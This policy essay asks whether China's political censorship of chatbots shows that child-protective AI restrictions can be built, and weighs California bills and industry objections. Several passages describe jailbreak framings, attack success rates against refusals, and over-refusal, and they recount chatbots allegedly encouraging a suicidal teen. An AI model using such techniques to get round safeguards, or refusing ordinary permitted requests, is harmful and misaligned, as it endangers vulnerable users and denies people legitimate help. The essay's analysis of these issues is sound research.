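# What Political Censorship in Chinese AI Models Shows About the Feasibility of Targeted Restrictions

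## What China requires of AI models and what counts as a targeted restriction

AI models made in China avoid certain political subjects, above all Chinese politics. Chinese law requires this of companies that offer a model to the public. They comply partly by training the model to decline and partly by running software that checks users' messages and the model's replies. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi, a chatbot from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to help an ordinary citizen organise a lawful petition in Canada, and it offered "a practical framework". When they sent the same request with Chinese cities in it, Kimi declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

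The two requests differed only in the place names and the word for the government, so a general tendency to refuse requests about petitions cannot explain the refusal. The researchers also tried invented towns, such as Riverton and Oakvale, and the four Chinese-developed models in the study treated them about the same as foreign cities. American models showed the same sensitivity to China, but more weakly. Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because models from different countries also differ in their training data and their developers' choices. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect from a company under Chinese rules.

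Kimi's refusal looks like a *targeted restriction*, a limit on one kind of output or help that is meant to leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged. People who worry about chatbots and suicidal teenagers want a similar kind of limit, which is why an example of Chinese censorship is now used as evidence in arguments about child safety.

### What the 2023 rules forbid

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven Chinese central government ministries and agencies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) to serve the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a university or company that builds a model but does not offer it to the public.

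Article 4 contains the main political requirements. It requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve virtues, and bars content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Some of these categories would be familiar in any country's rules, but others, such as harm to the nation's image, could be applied to almost anything.

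The Measures do not name any forbidden topics. They do not mention the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, for example, because a public list of taboo subjects would draw attention to them. Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, a study of how Chinese internet companies censor on the state's behalf, add a second reason. If there were an official blocklist, a company could defend itself by pointing to whatever the list left out. So the government gives guidance on particular cases and otherwise leaves companies to compile their own lists, which differ from firm to firm. It can still hold a company liable for content that the company did not know was illegal, which gives companies a strong incentive to block content that may be legal.

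Two further articles affect how developers build the restriction. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the *producer* of what its service generates, so a company cannot defend itself by saying it only hosted someone else's words. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, report it, and correct the model through further training.

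### Registration, and the price of failure

Article 17 covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. They must file before launch, and according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an analysis from a Slovak think tank, filing requires the model to reach numerical pass marks on a set of test questions. The process is easier for a developer who builds an app on someone else's filed model. The developer registers with the regulator's local branch and shows users the model's name and number.

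By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. The register has grown fast. In early 2024 Yu, in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, counted 40 approved models and applications. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) recorded 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Whatever burden the requirement places on developers, they have still launched hundreds of products.

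Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers regulators to other statutes for penalties, including the Cybersecurity Law. An amended version of that law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Under its Article 69, operators who fail to stop, delete or report prohibited information first receive a warning and an order to correct the failure, according to the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If a company refuses or the case is serious, it can be fined up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000), and the people directly responsible can be fined up to 200,000 yuan, according to CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment*, a compliance guide. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that regulators can also shut down the app. If the other statutes don't cover a violation, the Interim Measures let regulators suspend the service.

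A large technology company can easily absorb the fine, so a shutdown is the greater threat. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The campaign targeted weak content filters and missing labels on AI-generated material as well as failure to file, so the figure is not a measure of action against political content. During the same campaign, Huawei added a check on AI filings to its app store. A developer that hasn't filed may therefore lose access to customers before any regulator contacts it.

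### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model starts out as billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, set more or less at random. The developer has it predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge amount of text, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each guess. By the end, the model has learned grammar, many facts, and a range of opinions that people express online. Yu points out that this material includes writing hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. At this stage the model can continue a piece of text, but it does not yet consistently help users or refuse requests.

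Those habits come from *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text, when developers shape how it answers and what it refuses. They show it examples of good replies. They also have people or other models grade its attempts, and adjust its weights to make highly graded kinds of reply more likely. If the examples pair requests for bomb recipes with polite refusals, the model becomes likely to decline those requests and others like them. Chinese developers use the same stage to bring answers into line with the Core Socialist Values. This does not require an explicit rule such as "if Tiananmen, refuse". The model generalises from examples, and can do so further than its developer wanted.

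*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) describes censorship as a two-step process. A model first recognises that a subject is sensitive, and its post-training then determines whether it answers straight, refuses, or bends the answer towards the official line. Frank paired questions on subjects sensitive in China with matched questions on other subjects, and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. After learning five sensitive subjects, the classifier could spot a sixth, unseen one with 94% to 100% accuracy across eight models. Accuracy was 99% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, an American model. The set held only 48 questions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But if a model that was not built to satisfy Chinese censors recognises these subjects about as well as the Chinese models do, then recognition is not what makes a model censor.

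A *service-level filter* is separate software that blocks a question, a search result or an answer without changing the model. Batke and Edelson describe filters that scan both users' messages and the model's replies for sensitive words and end the conversation if they find one. They also describe a DeepSeek chatbot that writes an answer, deletes it seconds later, and replaces it with "Let's talk about something else." The deletion suggests that a separate check removes the forbidden text after the model has produced it.

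The difference matters because many Chinese models have *open weights*, which means anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. The download does not include the company's filter. In early 2024, Yu compared the unfiltered models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, with the filtered versions on Chinese platforms.

A *jailbreak* is a request worded or framed to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. The user might present the request as fiction, ask for a translation of the forbidden text, or give the model a character to play. Jailbreaks are possible because post-training changes when the model will use its knowledge without removing that knowledge.

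### Four properties of a restriction

"Does the restriction work?" turns out to be several questions, and a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

The *direct refusal rate* is the share of plainly worded requests that a model refuses. It is easy to measure, and most headlines about censored chatbots are based on it. But it misses *deflection*, in which a model withholds the requested help without openly refusing. Liu and colleagues found deflection far more often in Chinese than in English, so counting refusals in English can make a model look less censored than it is.

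*Precision* is how closely what a model refuses matches what its developer meant it to refuse. The usual failure is *over-refusal*, or refusing requests outside the restriction's purpose. A model can also stray from a question without refusing it. When CEIAS asked a version of Kimi how Australia views the international order, the reply began with Australia and then drifted to the Communist Party of China and its commitment to peaceful development. Precision is also hard to judge in the Chinese case because there is no official list of forbidden topics, so an outsider has to infer what the model was meant to refuse before measuring how far its behavior differs.

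*Robustness* is how far a refusal survives jailbreaks and persistence. Liu and colleagues measure it with the *conditional attack success rate*: take the requests that the model first refused, attack each one under a fixed budget of attempts, and work out

conditional attack success rate = refused requests later answered ÷ all requests first refused.

The test allowed 64 attempts per request. A low success rate means the restriction is robust against that much effort, though one more attempt might still get past a refusal. A fragile restriction can still have an effect, because most people do not try very hard to get around it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, writing about Chinese internet censorship, uses the word *friction* for the way a restriction makes something harder to get without making it unobtainable.

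*Persistence* is whether a restriction remains when someone copies the model and runs it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues distinguish a filter, which applies only to the provider's own service, from a restriction in the weights, which every copy starts with. A person with the weights can still try to train that restriction away.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose two companies want their chatbots to stop writing starvation diets. Company A puts a word filter around its model, while Company B relies on post-training. A tester sends each chatbot 100 plain requests for a dangerous diet and 100 harmless questions about food. The tester then rewords whatever the chatbot refused and tries again, and finally repeats the plain requests on a downloaded copy of each model.

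| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a plain request for a dangerous diet | 98 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Refuses a harmless question about food | 40 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Gives in after rewording | 70 of 98 | 12 of 80 |
| Still refuses in a downloaded copy | 5 of 98 | 76 of 80 |

Company A has a clearly higher direct refusal rate, but its filter also turns away a patient who asks how long to fast before surgery, because it reacts to the word "fast". After the requests are reworded, A still blocks 28 of the original 100 and B blocks 68. Real filters can be much better than this one, and real post-training can be much worse. The example shows only that a restriction can have a 98% refusal rate and still be clumsy, easy to get round, and almost absent from the copy.

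The four properties matter more for some purposes than for others. A fourteen-year-old using a company's own app will not download the model's weights, so a filter that runs only on the company's servers may work well. But precision matters a great deal for that child, who may need to talk about the subject the filter blocks.

### Protective restrictions and the question they raise

A *welfare-protective restriction* is a targeted restriction meant to protect the wellbeing of users or, in a less common discussion, of the AI system itself. For users, the standard examples are bans on encouraging self-harm and on sexual conversation with minors, and limits on behaviour that fosters emotional dependence, such as a companion chatbot pleading with a lonely user not to log off. To protect an AI system, a developer could train it to end a conversation when a user keeps abusing it. Whether current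 models have any wellbeing to protect is an open question, but a developer could build the restriction without answering it.

China's rules require AI developers to protect users in some ways as well as follow political restrictions. Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which contains the political bans, also forbids endangering other people's physical or psychological well-being. Article 10 requires providers to take effective measures against over-reliance and addiction among minors. Separate interim measures on human-like interactive AI services came into force in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, and the regulator's November notice lists one such service among the new filings. These duties are not evidence that developers comply with them, and outsiders have mostly tested the political restrictions.

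Industry groups outside China have objected to protective rules on the ground that developers cannot meet them. China's record seems to weaken that objection, since over a thousand services have passed through a regime that demands control over what a model will say. But it does so only if the censorship succeeds on more than direct refusal rate, the easiest of the four properties to score well on, and if censorship is similar enough to the protective task. One difference is that a user who asks about Tiananmen generally names it, while someone growing dependent on a chatbot may never type anything that reveals the dependence.

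## The case that censorship proves protective restrictions can be built

China's record can support a simple argument for protective rules, even though political topics and personal distress differ. Set out as numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. The Chinese government ordered developers to keep a class of political material out of what their models tell the public.
2. Developers did so, and their general-purpose models stayed capable and competitive.
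3. The tools they used, post-training and service-level filters, do not depend on the subject restricted.
4. So where a model lacks some other targeted restriction, such as one that protects suicidal teenagers, the cause is weak incentive and not technical impossibility.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Its parts come from researchers, journalists, legislators and the parents of a boy who died, and some of these people might not agree with all of it.

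The argument is strongest as an *existence proof*, in which one working example shows that something can be built, no matter who built it or how many earlier attempts failed. Someone can detest Chinese censorship and still cite it against a company that says nobody can restrict a general-purpose model to order. The vagueness of China's rules strengthens the argument. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes a trade-association official who called the restrictions in one child-safety bill "vague and unworkable". Chinese companies have built restrictions to satisfy a ban on harming the nation's image, which is hardly more exact.

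Political censorship in Chinese AI models shows that some targeted restrictions are possible, but it does not by itself show that a particular protective restriction is possible. The argument for a particular restriction also depends on the tools working across subjects.

### How well the premises hold

The best evidence that a narrow restriction exists comes from Liu and colleagues. The four Chinese-developed models they tested refused 86.1% of political requests set in China and 24.0% of otherwise identical requests set in foreign countries. The argument also requires that developers did this on purpose, because a pattern learned by accident from training text would not show that a company can build a restriction to order. Some of the effect may be accidental, since the American models, which are not subject to Chinese regulation, refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of the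 foreign ones. But the gap is about 62 percentage points in the Chinese models and 23 in the American ones, and political word filters have to be installed deliberately.

Chinese AI companies seem to have been able to bear the burden of censorship. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a direct competitor to OpenAI's o1, although the law required DeepSeek to build in censorship. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, write that Chinese AI companies face perhaps the highest compliance burden in the world and have caught up quickly anyway. They add that regulators have spent three years streamlining the process to avoid damaging the industry, so the burden was tolerable partly because the government kept lightening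 it. An earlier South China Morning Post opinion piece, *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, reports that employees of Chinese technology companies regarded the rules as "not being particularly onerous".

None of this shows that censorship didn't hold the companies back, since there are no uncensored versions of the same companies to compare them with. Two American critics of AI regulation, Lukianoff and Thierer, argue that building world-class AI and controlling what people may ask "do not sit comfortably together". They may be right in the long run, but the case that protective restrictions can be built requires only that companies could bear the burden.

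Yu lists two tools, post-training and keyword filtering, and neither is specific to politics. A keyword filter, for example, will block whatever words someone puts into it.

Chinese companies have also restricted their products for non-political reasons. In June 2025, Alibaba and Tencent froze AI tools during the national college entrance exam (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*). According to City News Service (2026), ByteDance's chatbot Doubao rejected photos of exam questions during exam hours but would still identify a landscape photo, while Kimi rejected every image. Doubao's approach is a good example of a targeted restriction. Blocking all images, as Kimi did, is a simpler way to get the same result. However, exam questions are fairly easy for software to recognise, and the restriction lasted only as long as the exam.

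Because the tools are general, a developer can try them on self-harm, but the four premises don't guarantee that the tools will work as well there as they do for political censorship.

### What incentives can explain

Chinese developers have an incentive to comply before launch, because a model that fails the regulator's checks may never be released. Singer and Sheehan contrast this with California's law on companion chatbots, which addresses self-harm largely through corporate transparency and users' right to sue. Users can sue only after the harm has occurred, and a company may reasonably hope they never will.

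A company also can't pass the Chinese tests with a chatbot that refuses everything. According to a press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, models should reject no more than 5% of the test questions. Outside the tests, liability still pushes companies towards blocking too much.

If weak incentives are the main obstacle, a strong incentive to protect users should produce protective restrictions. China introduced something like that incentive in July 2026, when its rules on human-like AI services took effect. The rules ban AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). As the rules came in, Alibaba and ByteDance announced that they would shut down the features that let users of their main chatbots create and talk to AI characters, according to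 China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). People also used these features to learn languages and practice writing.

The timing suggests that the incentive worked by making the companies withdraw the product. They may have been able to build a narrower restriction but found it cheaper to remove the product. The episode is good evidence that rules change what companies do, but it is no evidence that a company can make a companion chatbot safe while keeping it on the market.

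The argument's last step also has a gap, because a restriction can be missing for reasons other than impossibility or weak incentive. USC Viterbi's *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (2025) concerns a company that did not want to "censor" its chatbot, Nomi, even after that conversation. A company that says this may be protecting its revenue, or it may sincerely object to censorship. Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that liability could make chatbots respond worse to people in distress. Someone who agrees with them could accept that a restriction is feasible and still not want it.

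### Who holds which part

The comparison between Chinese and American chatbots gained attention after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. He had confided in ChatGPT for months, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tried similar conversations on three Chinese chatbots and found them more cautious than ChatGPT had been with Raine. The group is critical of the censorship, and Colville accuses Chinese developers of "straightjacketing their models" for the state. But he thinks that Chinese AI "may be far ahead of Silicon Valley" on child welfare and that American developers should review their "values and performance". In its newsletter, Lingua Sinica, the group mentions the political restrictions alongside the apparently stronger protection of children and asks,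 "Does this really have to be a choice?"

Colville does not argue that skill at censorship made the chatbots safer, and one of Colville's findings counts against the explanation based on incentives. In its safety standard, the regulator tells companies to test for content that endangers people's physical and mental health, but the sample questions for that item are overwhelmingly about health disinformation, and none is about suicide. If Chinese chatbots do treat suicidal users carefully, companies' fear of failing this part of the test is probably not the main reason.

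In the Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI Suicide Problem Knows No Borders*, Thorbecke (2025) says that Chinese developers "may be doing something right". But Thorbecke calls a personal test of DeepSeek "purely anecdotal" and considers it just as likely that AI-related suicide cases exist in China and the country's controlled media never report them. Thorbecke wants companies to share research on preventing such harm and asks China to be open about its own record.

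The closest parallel to the existence proof is in the Raines' lawsuit, which uses copyright as its example. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that ChatGPT refuses to supply copyrighted song lyrics, film scripts or the full text of books, and that OpenAI "chose not to" use the same capabilities in conversations about suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content outright from July 2022 until May 2024, when the company replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation and let users "feel heard and understood". If that is right, OpenAI once had the kind of rule the parents want, and didn't need an example from China or copyright.

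These are one side's allegations. When the parents first sued, OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The comparison has an advantage over the Chinese one because it involves the same company and product, but it has a similar weakness, since a request for a famous song's lyrics usually names the song.

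Critics of the industry make the claim about motives. In a statement about the lawsuit published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Camille Carlton of the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology blames an industry "focused on market dominance above all else". The news site Futurism comes closest to making the whole argument. It calls the spread of poorly supervised chatbots into mental health "an active choice made by AI companies" and uses China as its example, though it concedes that Chinese models such as DeepSeek have shown similar problems.

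In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, which the legislature passed in September 2025. Her fact sheet, the California State Assembly's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, says that companies developed these technologies "for profit rather than children's well-being". It says the bill would leave educational uses alone and target "simply the harmful use cases", which assumes that developers can separate the two. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that any companion chatbot released to children should be "safe by design". Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, backed the bill. The group and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support for a rival bill, SB 243, after amendments weakened it. Their case for AB 1064 rests on harm to children and companies' duty to prevent it, and depends little on China's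 censorship of chatbots.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The Chinese example is good evidence for the *weak conclusion* that a developer can impose some narrow restriction on a general-purpose model with tolerable drawbacks. This is enough to answer the claim that such restrictions are impossible in principle. The *strong conclusion* is that a restriction can be both narrow and robust, so that it still holds when a user rewords the request or keeps pressing.

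SB 243 is the less demanding of the two California bills. It requires a "protocol" for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and "reasonable measures" to stop a companion chatbot from directing minors to engage in sexual conduct. The weak conclusion is substantial evidence that companies can do this. AB 1064 would bar them from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots are "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Any company can foresee that some teenagers will rephrase a question or ask it again, so companies could meet that standard only if something close to the strong conclusion were true.

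People use "robust" to mean several things, which makes it easy to move from the weak conclusion to the strong one. It can mean that the model reliably refuses a plain request, which is more precisely a high direct refusal rate. It can also mean that the restriction survives a deliberate jailbreak, or that it holds up through months of conversation with someone who isn't trying to break it.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Raines' complaint cites OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model their son used. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when each test was a single prompt and 73.5% when the test ran over several turns. The jailbreak tests by Liu and colleagues don't cover long conversations, because each attempt starts a new conversation with no memory of the last. They measure whether a model still refuses when a request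 is reworded, while Thorbecke worried that months of use had weakened the safeguards in Raine's case.

The argument works only if "robust" means the same thing in the premise about China and in the conclusion about protecting people. If it means refusing plain requests, the argument holds up fairly well, but GPT-4o already had a perfect score for that. If it means surviving jailbreaks, Chinese censorship has to survive them, but the attacks by Liu and colleagues overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English.

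## The case that protective restrictions cannot be built to order

The main American argument that developers cannot meet protective rules comes from the fight over AB 1064, the stricter of California's two companion-chatbot bills. Trade groups wrote to legislators and the governor in June, August and September 2025 and called parts of the bill "impossible", "unworkable" and "unadministrable". They mostly used these words about the bill's drafting and hardly ever about a safeguard, so their letters answer the comparison with China less directly than they seem to.

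The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), a staff analysis that reprints both sides' arguments, sets out what the bill would have done. An operator could offer a companion chatbot to someone under 18 only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of conduct:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
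- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexual interactions
- "excessive sycophancy", which meant putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety
- optimising for engagement in a way that overrode the other five

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

### What the trade groups called impossible

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, led the opposition. In June, its *Floor Alert* objected that an early version of the bill did not define "harmful ongoing emotional attachment". CCIA and its allies said nobody could comply with that term "without effectively denying all AI service to children". The phrase does not appear in the final list of six harms.

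In its August letter, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), CCIA called a rule against training on children's personal information "unworkable". Its example was a parent who types in a ten-year-old's date of birth when asking for a birthday poem. This is a reasonable worry about data, but it doesn't bear on what a chatbot may say to a suicidal teenager.

CCIA used the strongest wording in September, in its *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025). By then the bill defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a lasting humanlike relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on "matters personal to the user". CCIA called the last criterion "effectively impossible to comply with".

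That is an odd thing to say about a definition, which determines whether a product is covered, not what a company must do to comply. The bill also covered only chatbots that did all three things, so a developer could have avoided it by switching off memory, as CCIA more or less acknowledged. CCIA's real complaint was that the bill would cover nearly every chatbot. That may well be right, but it doesn't show whether a company can stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

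The staff analysis includes two claims from the coalition that are closer to engineering arguments. One is that the bill would "break" general-purpose models, because a chatbot depends on the model underneath it and "there is no way to separate the two". This argument is weak because a company can put a filter around a model, or give teenagers a different version of the service, without changing what adults get.

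The other claim is stronger. A chatbot might offer ordinary weight-loss tips to a user with an eating disorder, and it "would have no knowledge of that disorder unless the user disclosed it". More training can't supply that fact. It is doubtful that ordinary tips would count as "encouraging" disordered eating, but the missing information would be a problem however the restriction was worded.

### Four kinds of objection

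The opponents' claims fall into four groups, and most of them mix technical, legal and cost arguments.

| Objection | Technical part | Legal part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer can guarantee that an output never occurs | Some users will get past any safeguard | Companies may be liable for every failure | Damages and penalties |
| The harm is too vague to build to | Developers have no clear target to train or test for | Courts and auditors may disagree about what counts | Audits and legal advice |
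| A restriction wide enough to be safe would block useful speech | Software may confuse helpful replies with harmful ones | Minors have a right to receive information | Lost tutoring and support |
| The service cannot know who is a child | Children lie about their age | Age checks may burden adults' speech | Loss of privacy |

CCIA's argument about guarantees depends on the word "foreseeably". In August and September it wrote that "at least some users will try to escape the bounds of any restrictions", and that some children will pose as adults. On that basis, every chatbot is arguably "foreseeably capable" of the listed conduct. CCIA predicted that developers would then stay out of California or demand proof of age from everyone.

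The premise about users is true, but the conclusion depends on how a court would have read the bill. In Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*, the bill's sponsor described it as keeping companion chatbots from minors "unless they have guardrails to protect against harm". On that reading, a company with good guardrails could comply even if a determined teenager got past them. The bill's text fits CCIA's reading better, because compliance depends on what the chatbot can do, not on how hard the company tried to prevent it.

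A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) raised the same objection in 2026 to SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023. The coalition wrote in April that SB 1119 seemed to ask operators to foresee and prevent all future harms, which "would not be possible" (*CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119*, 2026). In a June letter on AB 2023, CalChamber (2026) added, "No product, service, or technology can be designed to eliminate all risk".

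That is true, but the bills asked operators only to "reasonably mitigate" risks, which is a much lower bar. The coalition's objection about hindsight was stronger, because a risk that nobody singled out beforehand can look obvious to a jury after a child has been hurt. According to the copy of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the final version limits the duty to risks that the operator's own assessment identifies, so legislators could answer much of this objection by redrafting.

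#### Vague harms

CalChamber's main complaint about vagueness concerned the phrase "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". A "child" could be six or seventeen. The coalition asked how a developer would tell severe harm from the disappointment, embarrassment or loneliness that many children feel anyway. It also said that suggesting journaling or exercise to a stressed student, or saying "I'm here if you want to keep talking", might break the rules against treating a child's condition or encouraging longer conversations.

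In April the coalition called the emotional-harm standard "incredibly difficult to interpret, let alone implement". By July, legislative staff were summarising the objection as "nearly impossible to interpret or implement" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The change is small, but someone who reads only the summary will think industry made a stronger claim than it did in April.

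In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the think tank ITIF raises a similar objection to rules against sycophancy. It calls the term overly broad and notes that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite where another finds them sycophantic. But ITIF also cites research in which the AI company Anthropic found 9% of its chatbot's answers sycophantic, and suggests giving parents a setting to control such language. Anthropic's researchers must have had a workable definition to count the answers, and a company would need one to build the setting. A definition good enough for research may still be too loose for a law with penalties of up to $15,000 per child, which SB 1119 then proposed for intentional violations.

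China's experience with equally vague rules only partly answers the objection. Chinese developers get official guidance and a test before launch, while a Californian developer might not learn what the law prohibits until it is sued. Chinese companies also tend to block too much, as the American trade groups say developers would in California.

#### Useful speech and the veto

The coalition against AB 1064 asked what a chatbot should say when a seven-year-old asks if Santa is real, or when a child asks if a sick parent will die. The ban on excessive sycophancy might seem to require a blunt factual answer. The coalition expected that many developers would avoid the risk by limiting access and giving users less information. ITIF similarly predicts that companies would overcorrect under laws that impose a general duty to protect minors from harm, and that young people would find it harder to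 get help with suicide, eating disorders or sexuality.

Alibaba and ByteDance's decision to drop their character features when China's July 2026 rules came in is some evidence for this prediction.

Newsom accepted this objection. He wrote in his veto message that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products, and that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely. He did not describe the safeguards as impossible. He had just signed SB 243, which requires a suicide protocol, and he promised to work on another bill the following year.

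Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, noted that the message echoed criticisms from the industry groups CCIA, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress had come to embrace SB 243 as an alternative, so they presumably thought companies could build the protocol. TechNet opposed both bills.

The argument about useful speech also has a constitutional side. CCIA cited *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. If a court applied that reasoning to chatbots, it could strike down even a restriction that works perfectly. The Assembly committee's staff replied that courts might not extend children's right to information to machine-generated text. The law is unsettled, and the staff are not neutral, because the committee's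 chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote AB 1064.

#### Age and cost

The trade groups don't really claim that services can't identify children. CCIA objected that age checks would be "intrusive and privacy-violating". ITIF adds that some adults have no government ID, but it also reports that Yoti, an age-estimation company, has a "positive rate" of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds. That rate doesn't measure how many adults the software mistakes for children, and those adults would have to prove their age.

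Operators can avoid checking everyone's ID. CalChamber welcomed SB 1119's use of an age signal that a parent sets up on the child's device. The final law also allows an operator to give every user the protections meant for children without determining anyone's age, though adults would then face the same restrictions.

CCIA's largest cost estimate was that AB 1064 could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. CCIA took forecasts that AI will raise economic output by 1% to 15% and applied those percentages to the state's $266 billion in tax receipts. The figures are for a scenario in which California misses most of AI's economic benefit because the bill effectively bans most practical uses or restricts them to a tiny share of users. It is hard to believe that a bill about minors and companion chatbots would do that. The American Innovators Network made a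 more plausible complaint about SB 1119 on behalf of startups, which was that yearly audits burden small companies most. But that complaint is about who can afford a safeguard, so a large company can't use it to show that the safeguard is infeasible.

### What the companies themselves say

AI developers rarely say in public that a safeguard cannot be built, and their reported defences in the best-known lawsuits rest on other arguments. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that Raine repeatedly bypassed its safety mechanisms, as Storyboard18 reported. This argument comes closest to the trade groups' point about users who escape restrictions.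 But OpenAI was saying that it had safeguards and that Raine was at fault for getting round them, which is different from saying that nobody could have built better ones.

Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, used a free-speech defence when it asked a court to dismiss a suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. According to the Assembly committee's staff, the judge rejected that defence in the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, and the case later settled.

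Elon Musk's company xAI also went to court, over a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI sued days before the law was due to take effect, and CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reported xAI's claim that the law violates the First Amendment. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes a ruling in which the judge noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images.

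OpenAI has gone further and backed a protective law. In a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the company "strongly supports" the bill and describes safeguards it already applies automatically to teenage users. Its published rules for conversations with under-18s prohibit romantic engagement, encouraging emotional dependence, and claiming to be human or sentient. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

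A letter of support does not show that the safeguards work, and a large company may welcome rules that smaller rivals will struggle to afford. Still, TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, had asked for changes to the same bill. It is hard to argue that the industry cannot comply when one of its largest companies is asking the governor to sign.

### Why nobody can promise "never"

In their letters, the trade groups did not make the best technical argument against a rule like AB 1064. The committee's staff come close to it when they note that the output of such models is not always predictable.

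As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training can make a harmful continuation extremely unlikely, but it doesn't normally reduce the probability to zero. Many services discard the least likely options before choosing one, which makes some sentences impossible. A filter can also guarantee that a particular word never appears, but it can't guarantee that a harmful meaning never does, because a developer can't list every sentence that would encourage a child to starve, and a reply may be harmful only because of what the child said an hour earlier.

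Small probabilities add up over many conversations. If each conversation has an independent probability *p* of producing a forbidden reply, the chance of at least one in *N* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

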